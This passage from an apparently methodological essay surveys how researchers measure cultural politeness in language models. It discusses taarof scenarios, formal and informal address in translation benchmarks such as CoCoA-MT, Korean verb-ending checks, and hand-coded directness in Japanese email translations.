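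The models' scores resemble those of the non-Iranians, which fits the outsider explanation. However, two groups can score 42 per cent by making different mistakes, and if the 11 non-Iranians were mostly Westerners, the resemblance would fit either explanation. The results by topic are more informative, because all five models did best on gifts, and Sadr and colleagues point out that Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also call for refusing a gift at first. A model that was direct on every topic should have accepted gifts as readily as lunches, whereas one that had learned the custom from other cultures should do better on gifts. The gift scenarios may also have been easier.

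Evidence from English also suggests that models aren't simply direct by default. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao, 2026) looked at how people and models give feedback on things like a friend's performance or creative work. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, relied too heavily on hedging and other ways of keeping a polite distance, even in positive situations where people preferred compliments and shows of interest. Readers still preferred the models' responses. So these models can be less direct than English speakers in English and still miss an indirect ritual in Iran.

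The outsider explanation is incomplete too, because a real outsider would not do better when addressed in Persian. DeepSeek V3 reached 68.6 per cent in Persian, above the 60.0 per cent that heritage speakers scored in English. The best reading is that these models answered like outsiders when prompted in English, partly because the English prompts did not elicit what they had learned. To test the directness explanation properly, researchers could give the scenarios to outsiders from both the United States and Japan and compare the errors item by item. If the models made the American errors and avoided the Japanese ones, that would justify the label "Western".

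### Newer models writing in other languages

Two studies from 2026 cover newer models, though neither tests taarof. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had three models write emails to a supervisor asking a favour, disagreeing or refusing a task, then counted markers of indirectness and softening, such as hedges and apologies.

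| Markers per 100 words | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.57 | 8.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.02 | 11.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.65 | 11.89 |

All three models adapted to the language, though GPT-5.5 adapted the least. Each figure is an average over only nine emails. The researchers also translated the Japanese emails into English before counting, which may have hidden differences in honorifics.

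The same study gives a rough comparison with people. Japanese employees wrote one email unaided and then edited two AI drafts for other scenarios. When they edited the drafts with the most markers, all written from Japanese prompts, they kept 90 per cent of the wording, and the resulting emails were within 0.23 markers per 100 words of their unaided ones. This suggests those drafts were about as indirect and softened as the employees' own writing. But Sakai and colleagues had picked the highest-scoring draft of six for each scenario, so a typical draft might have fewer markers. When the employees edited drafts written from English prompts and then translated into Japanese, their emails had 3.70 fewer markers than their unaided ones. A faithful translation of an English draft can therefore sound abrupt in Japanese.

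Some testers ask a model in English to answer as "a native Korean speaker" instead of asking it in Korean. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, show that the two methods give different results. They put 600 questions about personal conflicts to eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, in English and 12 other languages. When the models had to choose a course of action, they chose confrontation in 34.1 per cent of cases in ordinary English, 32.3 per cent in English with a native-speaker persona, and 28.8 per cent in the other languages. The persona closed only about a third of the gap between English and the other languages. No native speakers judged the answers, so the study does not establish which method comes closer to what people in those communities would advise.

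### Endorsing a value and phrasing a message

Giving the model a questionnaire about cultural values would be quicker, but its answers would be weak evidence of its style, since a speaker who values respect still has to know which wording shows it to a particular reader. The same limit applies to the result reported in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), where models asked to answer as a "typical person" fell in the Catholic European part of a world map of values based on survey answers.

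Questionnaires do not even predict a model's choices well. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, a standard values questionnaire and then thousands of dilemmas from Reddit, each with four possible actions. The values the models endorsed correlated at only 0.32 with the values behind the actions they chose, compared with 0.41 for 47 people. Wording is even further removed from questionnaire answers, since two people who both refuse a request can word the refusal very differently.

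One likely reason is that direct survey questions often draw neutral or safety-minded answers, as *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) adds that a model's survey answers are not guaranteed to match the values in the text it writes. A questionnaire is useful for studying opinions, but to learn how a model writes to a supervisor, a tester needs to read emails the model has written for that purpose.

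### How names and wording pass for cultural knowledge

Free writing can also mislead, because a story about Monsieur Léon eating a croissant seems French even if only the names and the food are. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such cues matter in an audit of 89,253 outputs from 12 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4. The models completed sentences and wrote stories and news items about 18 occupations in English, French and Chinese, although only nine of the models contributed French text.

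For the cultural part of the audit, a model picked out markers such as place names, dishes and festivals, and rated each from 1 to 7 for its relevance to the English, French and Chinese contexts. In all three languages, the markers scored highest for the context matching the language of the generated text, by an average of 2.4 to 4.8 points. On its own, this looks like cultural understanding.

Feng and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell which language each marker came from. Its accuracy was 0.991 with the original wording, compared with 0.333 for guessing. Accuracy fell to 0.721 when they translated the markers into English, and to 0.558 when they also replaced names with a neutral word. Wording and names had therefore provided about two-thirds of the advantage over guessing. The rest remained, so the models' choice of content also differed somewhat between languages.

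The audit drew its markers from only 3,926 texts, 6.6 per cent of the stories and news items. Human raters accepted 80 per cent of the markers they checked, but their relevance scores agreed only loosely with the automated ones. The audit also did not measure politeness, and its controls need adapting to do so, because translating a Japanese email into English to remove the language cue would also remove the verb endings that carry much of the politeness. A tester can hide names and places from the graders but has to keep the original grammar.

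### Controls for a test of politeness

Suppose a tester asks a model to write an email in Japanese requesting more time for a report. The model may include an apology, *-sama* and a polite closing because they suit the relationship, or only because Japanese business emails usually contain them. The most useful control is to keep the names and the request the same but change the reader from a manager to an old school friend. If the email stays equally formal, the model has learned a template. For rituals like taarof, the equivalent control is a scenario in which the ritual would be wrong.

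The tester should also vary how the prompt signals the culture, testing language, country and names separately. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a 14.8-million-prompt study by Tonneau and colleagues in which different cues for the same social group changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. Changing the cue could even reverse the conclusions about bias. A model that writes well to "Tanaka-san" may therefore do worse when the prompt mentions only a manager in Osaka.

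Another good check is to change a detail that should not affect the response. Sadr and colleagues wrote 110 pairs of taarof scenarios that differed only in gender and had the same expected response. GPT-4o met the expectation in 43.6 per cent of cases when the user was a woman and 30.9 per cent when the user was a man. Some of its correct answers relied on stereotypes, such as that men should pay for meals. Yes-or-no grading counts those answers as successes, so someone has to read a sample of the responses.

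The scenarios themselves can be flawed. One in TaarofBench has a professor in Iran inviting students to a Thanksgiving dinner. *PILAPS* (2026), a test of implied meaning in English and Chinese, warns that directly translated items may measure flaws in the translation rather than in the model. It adapted items to each culture or collected them separately, and had native speakers answer some of them. For the Japanese email, one can similarly ask Japanese employees to write to the same manager and the same friend. The difference between their two emails is then the standard for the model, and it may be smaller than a business etiquette textbook would suggest.

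If a model does the grading, people need to check its grades in each language and on the forms that matter. In *LoCar* (2026), a study of in-car assistants, model judges confused two similar levels of Korean politeness, and their agreement with people on honorifics was only 0.69. Adding a simple program that checked the verb endings raised agreement to 0.94.

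## Counting forms of address and honorifics

A wrong form of address is the easiest fault to count, because many languages force a choice of form in almost every sentence that addresses someone. A tester can give a model a few hundred English sentences containing "you", with no hint of who is speaking to whom, and count how often each form appears in the translations. The counts show which form the model favors by default. To decide whether the model overuses that form, the tester also needs to know what native speakers write in the same situation.

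### The procedure, with an example

The source sentences need a "you" that could be translated with either the formal or the informal pronoun. "Did you get my message?" is suitable, but adding "sir" would call for the formal pronoun, and "Did you brush your teeth?" sounds like a parent talking to a child, which calls for the informal one. The "you" should also refer to one person, since French speakers say *vous* to any group, even close friends. The prompt should ask only for a translation, because if it includes a sample translation with the German *Sie*, the model may copy that choice.

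The tester then labels each output as familiar, polite or unmarked. "Ist meine Nachricht angekommen?" ("Has my message arrived?") is unmarked because it doesn't require a choice between *du* and *Sie*. Outputs that mix the two forms need a separate label.

Suppose a shop wants to know how a model would address its German customers. The tester has the model translate 200 English messages and finds *Sie* in 124, *du* in 52 and neither in 24. Of the 176 that made a choice, 124 are polite, or 70.5 per cent. A different set of 200 messages would have given a slightly different figure, and the Wilson interval estimates by how much:

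(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.705, *n* = 176 and *z* = 1.96 (the value for 95 per cent confidence), the interval runs from 63 to 77 per cent.

Next, the tester collects 200 messages that the shop's German staff wrote themselves to similar customers. *Sie* appears in 88, *du* in 80 and neither in 32, so the polite share is 88 out of 168, or 52.4 per cent. The model's polite share is 18 percentage points higher. The standard error of this difference is √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂), or 5.2 points. This gives an interval of 8 to 28 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

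These intervals assume the messages are independent. If most of the 200 come from a handful of conversations, the real uncertainty is larger. Translating each message five times shows whether the model's choice varies between runs, but the sample size is still 200 messages, not 1,000.

The model could write *Sie* in 52 per cent of messages, as the staff do, and still choose badly, for example by addressing students as *Sie* and pensioners as *du*. If the staff vary the form by customer, the tester has to compare the rates for each kind of customer separately.

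### CoCoA-MT and its paired references

Testers can use an existing test set instead of writing their own sentences. Nădejde, Currey and colleagues (2022) built one for this purpose at Amazon's cloud division and published it in *CoCoA-MT*. They took English sentences from transcribed telephone conversations, simulated customer support calls, and typed chats about subjects such as sport and music. They chose sentences of 7 to 40 words that contained "you" (or, for Japanese, "I") and removed the surrounding conversation. English speakers then took out stock phrases such as "thank you".

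For each sentence, a professional translator wrote a formal version and then edited it into an informal one, changing as little as possible. In German, "Could you provide your first name please?" became *Könnten Sie bitte Ihren Vornamen angeben?* in the formal version and *Könntest du bitte deinen Vornamen angeben?* in the informal one. The researchers discarded sentences that the translators could not write in both forms. The first release had 600 test sentences each for French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese and Spanish. The set now also covers Dutch and Portuguese.

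The translators also marked the phrases that make each reference formal or informal, so a program can label new translations. The program labels a translation formal if it contains at least one phrase marked in the formal reference and none marked in the informal one, and informal in the reverse case. It leaves all other translations unlabelled.

Nădejde and colleagues checked the program's labels against those of professional translators. In German, the labels were right at least 96 per cent of the time, but the program found 86 per cent of the formal outputs and only 68 per cent of the informal ones, which skews the count towards formal. If a system produced 100 outputs of each kind, the program would find about 86 formal and 68 informal ones, giving a formal rate of 56 per cent instead of 50.

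It did worse in Japanese, where about 70 per cent of its labels were right, and it found roughly half of the outputs of each kind. Japanese translators can express the same politeness in many ways. In the formal training examples, the translators marked 915 different phrases, compared with 33 in Hindi, although the Japanese set was also two and a half times as large. Most of the marked Japanese words were verbs, and none were pronouns.

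The translators' own labels are therefore the best evidence of how systems behaved in 2022. They covered 300 sentences and two commercial translation systems. The two systems were formal in 69 and 73 per cent of outputs in French and 82 and 88 per cent in Hindi, but only 4 and 1 per cent in Italian. The split was nearly even in German. In Japanese the systems differed sharply, as the first was formal in 29 per cent of outputs and the second in 74 per cent.

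In a second test, Nădejde and colleagues ran their own systems on Reddit comments, which are usually informal, and customer service dialogues, which are usually formal, and had translators judge the output. With no instruction about formality, the French system used the expected form in about 7 per cent of the Reddit comments and 93 per cent of the customer service turns. For the Italian system, the figures were about 71 per cent and under 1 per cent. Each system mostly used one form in both settings, so the French output was usually too formal for Reddit and the Italian output too informal for customer service.

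### The defaults of a newer model

Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model that Google released in 2025 and has since replaced, on CoCoA-MT. They asked for translations without mentioning formality. The table shows what share of the outputs were formal, counting only those the matching program could label.

| | Topical chat | Telephone | Call centre |
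|---|---|---|---|
| French | 65.8% | 59.7% | 95.3% |
| Hindi | 68.2% | 51.8% | 95.0% |
| Japanese | 36.8% | 26.7% | 69.9% |
| German | 10.6% | 9.9% | 78.0% |
| Spanish | 2.7% | 6.2% | 56.3% |
| Italian | 1.4% | 3.9% | 29.4% |
| Dutch | 0.0% | 4.3% | 29.4% |

In every language, Gemma was more formal on call-centre text. The German rates average 33 per cent, which is not representative of any of the three kinds of text. If the prompts did not name the setting, the model must have inferred it from the wording, since a request for someone's first name sounds like customer service. The rates therefore reflect both the model's default and its response to cues in the text. Older systems were also more formal on call-centre text. The German system that Nădejde and colleagues trained was formal in 41 per cent of labelled outputs on chat and telephone text and 82.5 per cent on call-centre text.

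Given these figures, anyone who calls a model too casual needs to specify the language and the situation. Gemma's Italian was probably too casual for a call centre, since about 70 per cent of the labelled outputs were informal and agents normally say *Lei*. But its French used the formal form in about two-thirds of labelled outputs from friendly chats about sport and music, where many French speakers would say *tu*.

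The differences between languages are also evidence against English habits being the main cause. Many of the English sentences in CoCoA-MT are the same for every target language, so a habit carried over from English should have shifted French and Italian translations in the same direction. Instead, French leaned formal and Italian informal, both in the commercial systems of 2022 and in Gemma. This difference more likely comes from text in the target language. English may still make translations into every language a little more casual, but a comparison between languages cannot detect that.

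Merx and colleagues also found signs that the model's output follows conventions specific to each language. In one condition, the prompt described "a public discussion forum between two people who have just met", a situation they expected to call for formal language. Gemma was formal in 89.8 per cent of labelled Hindi outputs and 72.3 per cent of Japanese ones, well above its rates on the same kind of text without a description. In German the rate was only 7.4 per cent, and in Spanish and Italian about 2 per cent. Gemma could write formal German, since it did so in every labelled output when told to use a formal register.

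Merx and colleagues explain that Germans, Spaniards and Italians address strangers online informally, while deference to strangers is built into the grammar of Hindi and Japanese. This is plausible, but they did not count what people write on real forums, so 7.4 per cent could still be too casual, as it would be if German forum users wrote *Sie* to strangers in 30 per cent of posts.

### Testing the written-register explanation

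The idea that models lean formal predates today's chat models. In *In What Languages are Generative Language Models the Most Formal?*, Ersoy, Vizcarra and colleagues (2023) studied two families of multilingual models, BLOOM and XGLM, with up to 7.5 billion parameters. They gave each model short neutral openings, such as *Por la* ("For the") in Spanish, and had a native or proficient speaker label the continuations as formal or informal. Depending on the model, the formal share exceeded the informal share by 83 to 100 percentage points in Arabic and by 45 to 79 points in Spanish. The lean was weaker and less consistent in other languages. In English it ranged from 14 points toward formal to 13 toward informal, and in Bengali three of the four models leaned slightly informal.

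Those models were writing freely, and Ersoy and colleagues judged overall style, not just forms of address. They counted Arabic as formal if it contained no dialect words. Most of the Spanish continuations read like news or encyclopedia articles, which rarely address anyone. A model can write like that and still use *tú* when it translates a chat, so the result does not conflict with Gemma's low Spanish rates.

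Merx and colleagues tested a more specific version of the idea, their suggestion that models fall back on the written register of their training text, which suits news but not conversation. If so, translations of conversation should be least suitable in the languages where Gemma is most formal by default, while translations of news should show no such pattern.

The study measured suitability using a model judge, which rated from 0 to 100 how well a translation fit its audience and purpose. The ratings came from a separate set of texts, WMT24++, which the study matched to CoCoA-MT by type. It then compared the rankings of the seven languages on the two measures using Spearman's ρ, which is +1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed.

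| Formal rate on | Suitability on | ρ | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical chat | Social media | −0.96 | 0.003 |
| Telephone | Speech | −0.82 | 0.034 |
| Call centre | News | −0.07 | 0.906 |

A more formal default was associated with less suitable translations of social media and speech, but not of news. The news result suggests that the association isn't just due to Gemma translating worse into French and Hindi than into Dutch and Italian. The languages rank in almost the same order of formality on call-centre text as on chat, so a general weakness in French and Hindi should have lowered the news ratings too.

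This is good evidence for a link, but it comes from one model and seven languages. A common correction for running three tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.017, and the telephone result does not meet the lower threshold. French, Hindi and Japanese may also differ from the other four languages in some way that matters only in conversation. It would be better to test within one language whether chat messages translated with *vous* receive lower ratings than those translated with *tu*.

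The explanation that models always fall back on formal written prose also fits some languages better than others. It can account for *vous* in a friendly French chat, but not for the informal forms in about 90 per cent of labelled German chat translations. Much written German, including forum posts, uses *du*, so written text is not always formal. The results support the narrower claim that, in languages where models default to formal forms, this default makes translations of conversation less suitable.

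### Reading politeness from verb endings

Korean needs a different method because it marks politeness mostly in the verb. Three levels are common in modern conversation, each with its own verb endings. The table shows how a navigation system might announce at each level that it is setting off. The last two columns, from *LoCar*, the study of in-car assistants, give the agreement between model judges and people, averaged over eight judges.

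| Level | Typical use | "Setting off" | Judge alone | With ending check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *hae* | Close friends and family | 출발해 (*chulbalhae*) | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| *haeyo* | Everyday polite speech | 출발해요 (*chulbalhaeyo*) | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| *hapsyo* | First meetings, formal announcements | 출발합니다 (*chulbalhamnida*) | 0.56 | 0.97 |

The judges had to decide whether a response kept to the speech level it was supposed to use. They often confused *haeyo* and *hapsyo*, probably because both are polite.

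In the ending check, a small model splits the response into sentences, and a program compares the ending of each sentence with a list for the required level. If any sentence has an ending that belongs only to another level, the response fails. Otherwise it goes to the model judge. The check raised overall agreement from 0.69 to 0.94. The gain was largest for *hapsyo*, where GPT-5 mini's agreement with people rose from 0.48 to 1.00, but that score is based on 54 responses, and the human annotators agreed with one another least on *hapsyo*.

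The rule catches clear mismatches but cannot confirm that a response is right. Its lists for *hae* and *hapsyo* both include *-da* and *-kka*, so those endings cannot separate the two levels. This is a bigger problem for someone measuring a default, who has no required level to check against and must classify every output. Checking longer endings helps, because *-mnida* and *-mnikka* indicate *hapsyo*, whereas *-da* without *-mni-*, as in 출발한다 (*chulbalhanda*), usually belongs to the plain style of books and newspapers.

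A Japanese version could count *-masu* and *desu* separately from plain endings. This would measure politeness to the listener. Measuring respect for the person being discussed would require a separate list of verbs, such as *irassharu* ("to go, come or be", said of someone respected). *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) reports that systems translating English into Japanese are often too casual, or use honorifics in the wrong place, unless something in the system controls formality. A single score for correct honorifics would not show which of these errors a system makes.

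Hindi and Bengali writers must choose whether to use an honorific even when the text addresses nobody. "She is a doctor" is *ve chikitsak hain* in Hindi with an honorific and *vaha chikitsak hai* without. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) examined 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language about people, deities, animals and fictional characters to find out what native writers do. Honorifics appeared in 86.6 per cent of the Bengali articles and 77.9 per cent of the Hindi ones. When six language models wrote or translated text about 1,000 such figures, their choices differed from the Wikipedia pattern.

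A native baseline of this kind is not always a good target. Based on the ratios Mukherjee and colleagues report, about 82 per cent of Hindi Wikipedia articles about men used honorifics, compared with 68 per cent of those about women. A model that matched Hindi Wikipedia perfectly would reproduce that gap.

The labels used for the baseline also need checking. Mukherjee and colleagues labelled the articles with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which agreed with native speakers on 85 per cent of a Bengali sample. If the sample resembled the full set, a program that answered "honorific" every time would have done about as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. GPT-4o scored 0.47 in Bengali and 0.78 in Hindi, while two human annotators scored 0.89 and 0.97. When one form is much more common than the other, a tester should check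 the labels with kappa.

### Dropped pronouns and missing labels

A program that searches only for pronouns will miss most of the evidence in some languages. In *A contrastive study of the second-person pronouns tú/usted* (2026), more than 90 per cent of the Spanish translations of "you" relied on the verb ending alone. *¿Puedes enviarme el informe?* and *¿Puede enviarme el informe?* both mean "Can you send me the report?", and only the final *-s* of the verb shows that the first is familiar. The second can also mean "Can he or she send me the report?", so a program may need the rest of the message to label it. A pronoun search would find even less in Japanese, which favours leaving the pronoun out, as Tenzer and colleagues note.

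Simple word lists fail in other ways. Nădejde and colleagues cite a Spanish sentence beginning *¿qué piensas…?* ("what do you think…?"), which a rule-based program labelled formal even though *piensas* is an informal *tú* form.

Matching outputs against CoCoA-MT's marked phrases is more precise but leaves many of them unlabelled. When Merx and colleagues described a situation in the prompt, the program labelled 72 per cent of the German outputs but only 39 per cent of the Japanese ones. If it labelled the same share of Japanese chat translations when the prompt gave no description, the formal rate of 36.8 per cent would cover only 39 of every 100 outputs, about 14 of them formal. The other 61 could all be formal or all informal, so the true rate could be anywhere from 14 to 75 per cent. Few of those 61 are likely to be neutral, since the translators who labelled the commercial systems' outputs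 in 2022 found only 2 per cent of the Japanese ones neutral.

Leaving out unlabelled outputs can also overstate how well a model follows instructions. *Attribute-Controlled Translation with Preference Optimization* (Jauregi Unanue, Sadoughi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests for a specific level of formality and reported a stricter score alongside the usual one. With 16 examples in the prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored 0.987 on the usual measure and 0.703 on the strict one. Some of that drop may come from the labelling program's errors, because an output can have the right form in words that the reference did not use. The safest approach is to report the unlabelled share and have a native speaker label a sample of it.

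CoCoA-MT also covers a fairly narrow range of language. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues found that just 20 expressions made up 36 per cent of its marked text, and that the dataset shows formality mainly through personal pronouns. A model could get all the marked expressions right and still choose other words that are too stiff or too casual.

### Regional norms and switching within a text

The first French and Spanish references in CoCoA-MT follow the usage of France and Spain. The program may not recognise an Argentine translation with *podés*, the familiar *vos* form of "you can", because a reference from Spain would have *puedes*. Because of similar regional differences, Merx and colleagues had to leave Portuguese out of their correlation test. The prompt for one of their two sets of translations did not specify the region, so the formality rate and the suitability rating would have described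 different varieties of the language.

Regional differences can also be mistaken for differences in formality. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues used a language model to generate a set of formal and informal pairs. One of their examples marks the Portuguese *em directo* ("live", of a broadcast) as formal and *ao vivo* as informal. But *em directo* is the usual expression in Portugal and *ao vivo* the usual one in Brazil, so the pair may reflect region rather than formality.

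Counting sentence by sentence also doesn't show whether a system uses the same form throughout a text. If half of all German sentences have *Sie*, the system might be writing half of its letters entirely with *Sie* and half with *du*, or switching between them within every letter. Readers would find switching within a letter much stranger. *Unlocking Latent Discourse Translation in LLMs Through Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) treats consistent formality throughout a document as a requirement of good translation. A tester should therefore translate some complete texts and count how many contain both forms.

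A translation can switch between levels of formality even within a short passage. In the 2022 labels, 20 to 24 per cent of the Japanese outputs were either inconsistent or wrongly lacked a marker of formality. But not every switch is an error. Korean speakers often mix *haeyo* and *hapsyo* in one conversation, so the model's rate of switching should be compared with the rate in native texts.

### Human translations as a baseline

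Professional translators can also depart from native usage, so their translations are an imperfect standard, even though they already exist and match the source sentence by sentence. *A contrastive study of the second-person pronouns tú/usted* compared non-fiction translated into Spanish with non-fiction written in Spanish and found differences in how the pronouns were used, for instance to express a general "you", to mark a contrast or to add emphasis. Some of these differences made the translations less idiomatic or harder to follow.

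Human translations can also be too formal. Merx and colleagues noticed this in the reference translations of BOUQuET, the main test set in their study. A model that was too formal in the same way would look correct when compared with those references.

CoCoA-MT's informal references carry a similar risk, because the translators made them by changing the formal ones as little as possible. *Könntest du bitte deinen Vornamen angeben?* uses the familiar pronoun, but *angeben* ("to state") is typical of paperwork, and a friend would more likely ask *Wie heißt du?* ("What's your name?"). The pairs are good for identifying which form of address a model chose, but they do not show what a German would have written. For the shop in the example above, the baseline should be messages its staff first wrote in German, excluding any templates translated from English.

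## Coding directness and softening by hand, then asking native readers

A program can find *Sie* in a German email, but it can't easily measure how blunt a request is. "I need two more days" and "Would two more days be possible?" are the same request, and no formal pronoun or polite ending distinguishes them. Someone has to read each message and classify how direct its wording is. Native readers then have to judge whether the wording suits the situation, because a count of softening phrases doesn't show whether a reader would expect more of them.

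Tenzer and colleagues did both with English emails that GPT-4.5 translated into Japanese. Their study is small, but they published the prompts, counts and survey questions, so others can copy the method and see where it needs strengthening.

### Five emails and three prompts

Native speakers of American English who worked for a large technology company wrote the five emails. The content was fictional, but the researchers asked them to write as they naturally would at work. In each email, a subordinate writes to a supervisor about something delicate: asking for a two-day extension on a report, declining a work event outside office hours, objecting to an unrealistic timeline, apologising for sending incorrect data, or giving thanks that a proposal was approved.

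GPT-4.5 translated each email under three prompts, producing 15 Japanese texts. The *plain prompt* was only a request for a translation. The *audience prompt* gave the model the role of a translator experienced in Japanese business etiquette, described the email as written by an American subordinate to a Japanese supervisor, and requested a polite, respectful tone. The *detailed prompt* added that Japanese employees address a superior by surname and job title, open with a set phrase such as お世話になっております (*osewa ni natte orimasu*, roughly "thank you for your continued support"), often sign with their full name, avoid direct refusals, and apologise more when they impose on someone senior.

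Tenzer and colleagues conclude that users can get noticeably better translations by adding "one straightforward line of cultural context". But the audience prompt also asked for politeness outright, so the comparison can't show how the translation would have changed if the model had been told only that the reader was a supervisor. The detailed prompt has a similar problem, because a job title in the translation may only show that the model followed an instruction to use one.

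### The six categories

The coding scheme comes from House and Kádár's *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics*. Its categories are broad enough for almost any speech act in any language, and each contains narrower codes that can vary between languages.

*Forms of address*, which the scheme calls alerters, are the names and titles that get the reader's attention. The coder records each first name, surname, title and honorific suffix. Tenzer and colleagues included names in signatures as well as greetings.

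*Perspective* is who the request presents as acting. In "Could I have two more days?" it is the writer, and in "Could you give me two more days?" it is the reader. "Could we move the deadline?" includes both, and "Would it be possible to move the deadline?" mentions neither.

*Level of directness* is a ranking. These are the five levels that Tenzer and colleagues reported, applied to the same request.

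| Level | How the writer makes the request | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explicit performative | Names the act of requesting | "I request two more days." |
| 2. Hedged performative | Names the act, but less abruptly | "I'd like to ask for two more days." |
| 3. Want statement | States a wish or need | "I need two more days." |
| 4. Preparatory | Asks whether the request is possible | "Could I have two more days?" |
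| 5. Mild hint | Leaves the reader to work it out | "The figures won't arrive until Thursday." |

Coelho et al. (2026) describe a scale from the 1980s that starts with bare commands such as "Move your car". Its developers saw a polite request as a balance between being clear and not being coercive. A hint may be less coercive than a question, but the reader can miss it.

*Downgraders* are softeners inside the sentence that performs the speech act, such as "possibly" or "I'm afraid". *Upgraders* add force, like "really" in "I really need this today". Upgraders aren't necessarily rude. In Japanese emails to a superior, they often strengthen an apology or thanks.

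*Supportive moves* are phrases or sentences around the main act that prepare for it or justify it. They include reasons, which the scheme calls grounders, apologies that come before an imposition, and attempts to get agreement before revealing the request, such as "Could you do me a favour?"

### One sentence, coded

The main sentence of the request email begins "I'm writing to request a two-day extension" and then names the report. Tenzer and colleagues use this type of wording as their example of a hedged performative. The other codes in the table follow from the definitions.

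| Category | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Form of address | None | The supervisor's first name is in the greeting |
| Perspective | Writer | "I" is the one acting |
| Directness | Level 2 | "Request" names the act, and "I'm writing to" makes it less abrupt |
| Downgrader | None | "I'm writing" describes what the writer is doing |
| Upgrader | None | Nothing adds force |
| Supportive move | None | The reason comes in the next sentence |

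The downgrader row needs a rule for what counts as a softener, because two coders with different rules would report different amounts of softening in the same email. Some researchers count the "-ing" form of the verb, because "I'm hoping" sounds more tentative than "I hope". A coder who applied that rule mechanically would also count "I'm writing".

The next sentence begins with "Unfortunately" and explains that a dashboard is out of date. The explanation is a grounder, and "unfortunately" counts as a subjectiviser, a downgrader that presents something as the writer's own view. The apology for any inconvenience is not an apology preface because it comes later.

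A translator could keep the directness of the main sentence and change much of the rest, for example with 2日間の延長をお願いしたく、ご連絡いたしました。 (*Futsukakan no enchō o onegai shitaku, go-renraku itashimashita*), roughly "I am contacting you because I would like to request a two-day extension." This version still names the act of requesting, so it stays at level 2, but it drops the pronoun and uses humble verbs.

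If the translator instead wrote 延長していただきたく (*enchō shite itadakitaku*), "wishing to receive the favour of an extension", the wording would be level 3 because it states a wish without naming a request. A Japanese supervisor would probably find both versions suitably polite, so a difference of one level may mean very little.

The same form can also have different force in different languages. House and Kádár compare "Can you open the window?" with the Chinese 帮我打开窗户 (*Bāng wǒ dǎkāi chuānghu*), literally "Help me open the window." English speakers prefer a question with "can", while Chinese speakers may use an imperative. A coder who ranked both by grammar would call the Chinese speaker blunt for making an ordinary request. A Japanese translation should therefore be compared with an email that a Japanese employee would write, rather than with the English source.

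### What changed in the Japanese

The lead author, who studies cross-cultural pragmatics, trained a Japanese research assistant to use the scheme. They coded the English emails separately and resolved their differences line by line. The assistant then coded the 15 translations alone, flagging phrases that seemed distinctively Japanese, and the two created extra codes for these. The work took about 50 hours for the 20 texts, or two and a half hours each.

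This table gives the main counts, added up over the five emails. The totals in the rows marked "all" combine the narrower codes.

| | English | Plain prompt | Audience prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Honorific suffixes | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Job titles or roles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Perspective, all | 34 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Downgraders, all | 12 | 9 | 5 | 13 |
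| Self-deprecation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Upgraders, all | 7 | 7 | 15 | 13 |
| Intensifiers | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Apology prefaces | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Seeking agreement in advance | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Names changed most clearly. The translations kept all ten first names under the plain prompt and none under the audience prompt. Five returned under the detailed prompt, probably in the signatures, since that prompt mentioned full names. The English emails used only first names, so a model that needs surnames has to invent them or leave a gap. A translation tool would need to get them from a staff directory.

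Intensifiers also rose, from 7 under the plain prompt to 12 under each of the other two. Upgraders totalled 7 in the English and 7, 15 and 13 under the three prompts. Nearly all of the change came with the audience prompt, although Tenzer and colleagues describe a steady increase.

Softening changed less regularly, with downgraders falling from 12 in English to 9 and then 5 before rising to 13 under the detailed prompt. That prompt also produced the most self-deprecation. With it, GPT-4.5 added 私の確認不足 (*watashi no kakunin busoku*, "my failure to check properly") to the request for an extension, although the writer had blamed the dashboard for the delay. The translation therefore changed the writer's account of what happened as well as the tone.

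The English had no apology prefaces. The Japanese had two under the plain prompt, three under the audience prompt and two under the detailed one, so even the plain prompt added some Japanese softening. The plain prompt also produced three honorific passives, which make a request less imposing, compared with one under the audience prompt and two under the detailed one.

Some of these increases from zero are less impressive than they look, because English has no honorific suffixes or honorific passives, so any Japanese text that contains them will score higher than its source. The researchers also created the Japanese codes while reading the translations they were counting. A follow-up study should define the codes first and then apply them to new texts.

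The results only partly fit the English-habits explanation. GPT-4.5 kept first names under the plain prompt, as expected under that explanation. But the English had 34 perspective codes, most of them marking the writer as the one acting, and the plain translations had none, because GPT-4.5 left out the pronouns as Japanese writers normally do. It seems to have followed conventions that apply to most written Japanese, but kept English habits where the right choice depended on who was writing to whom.

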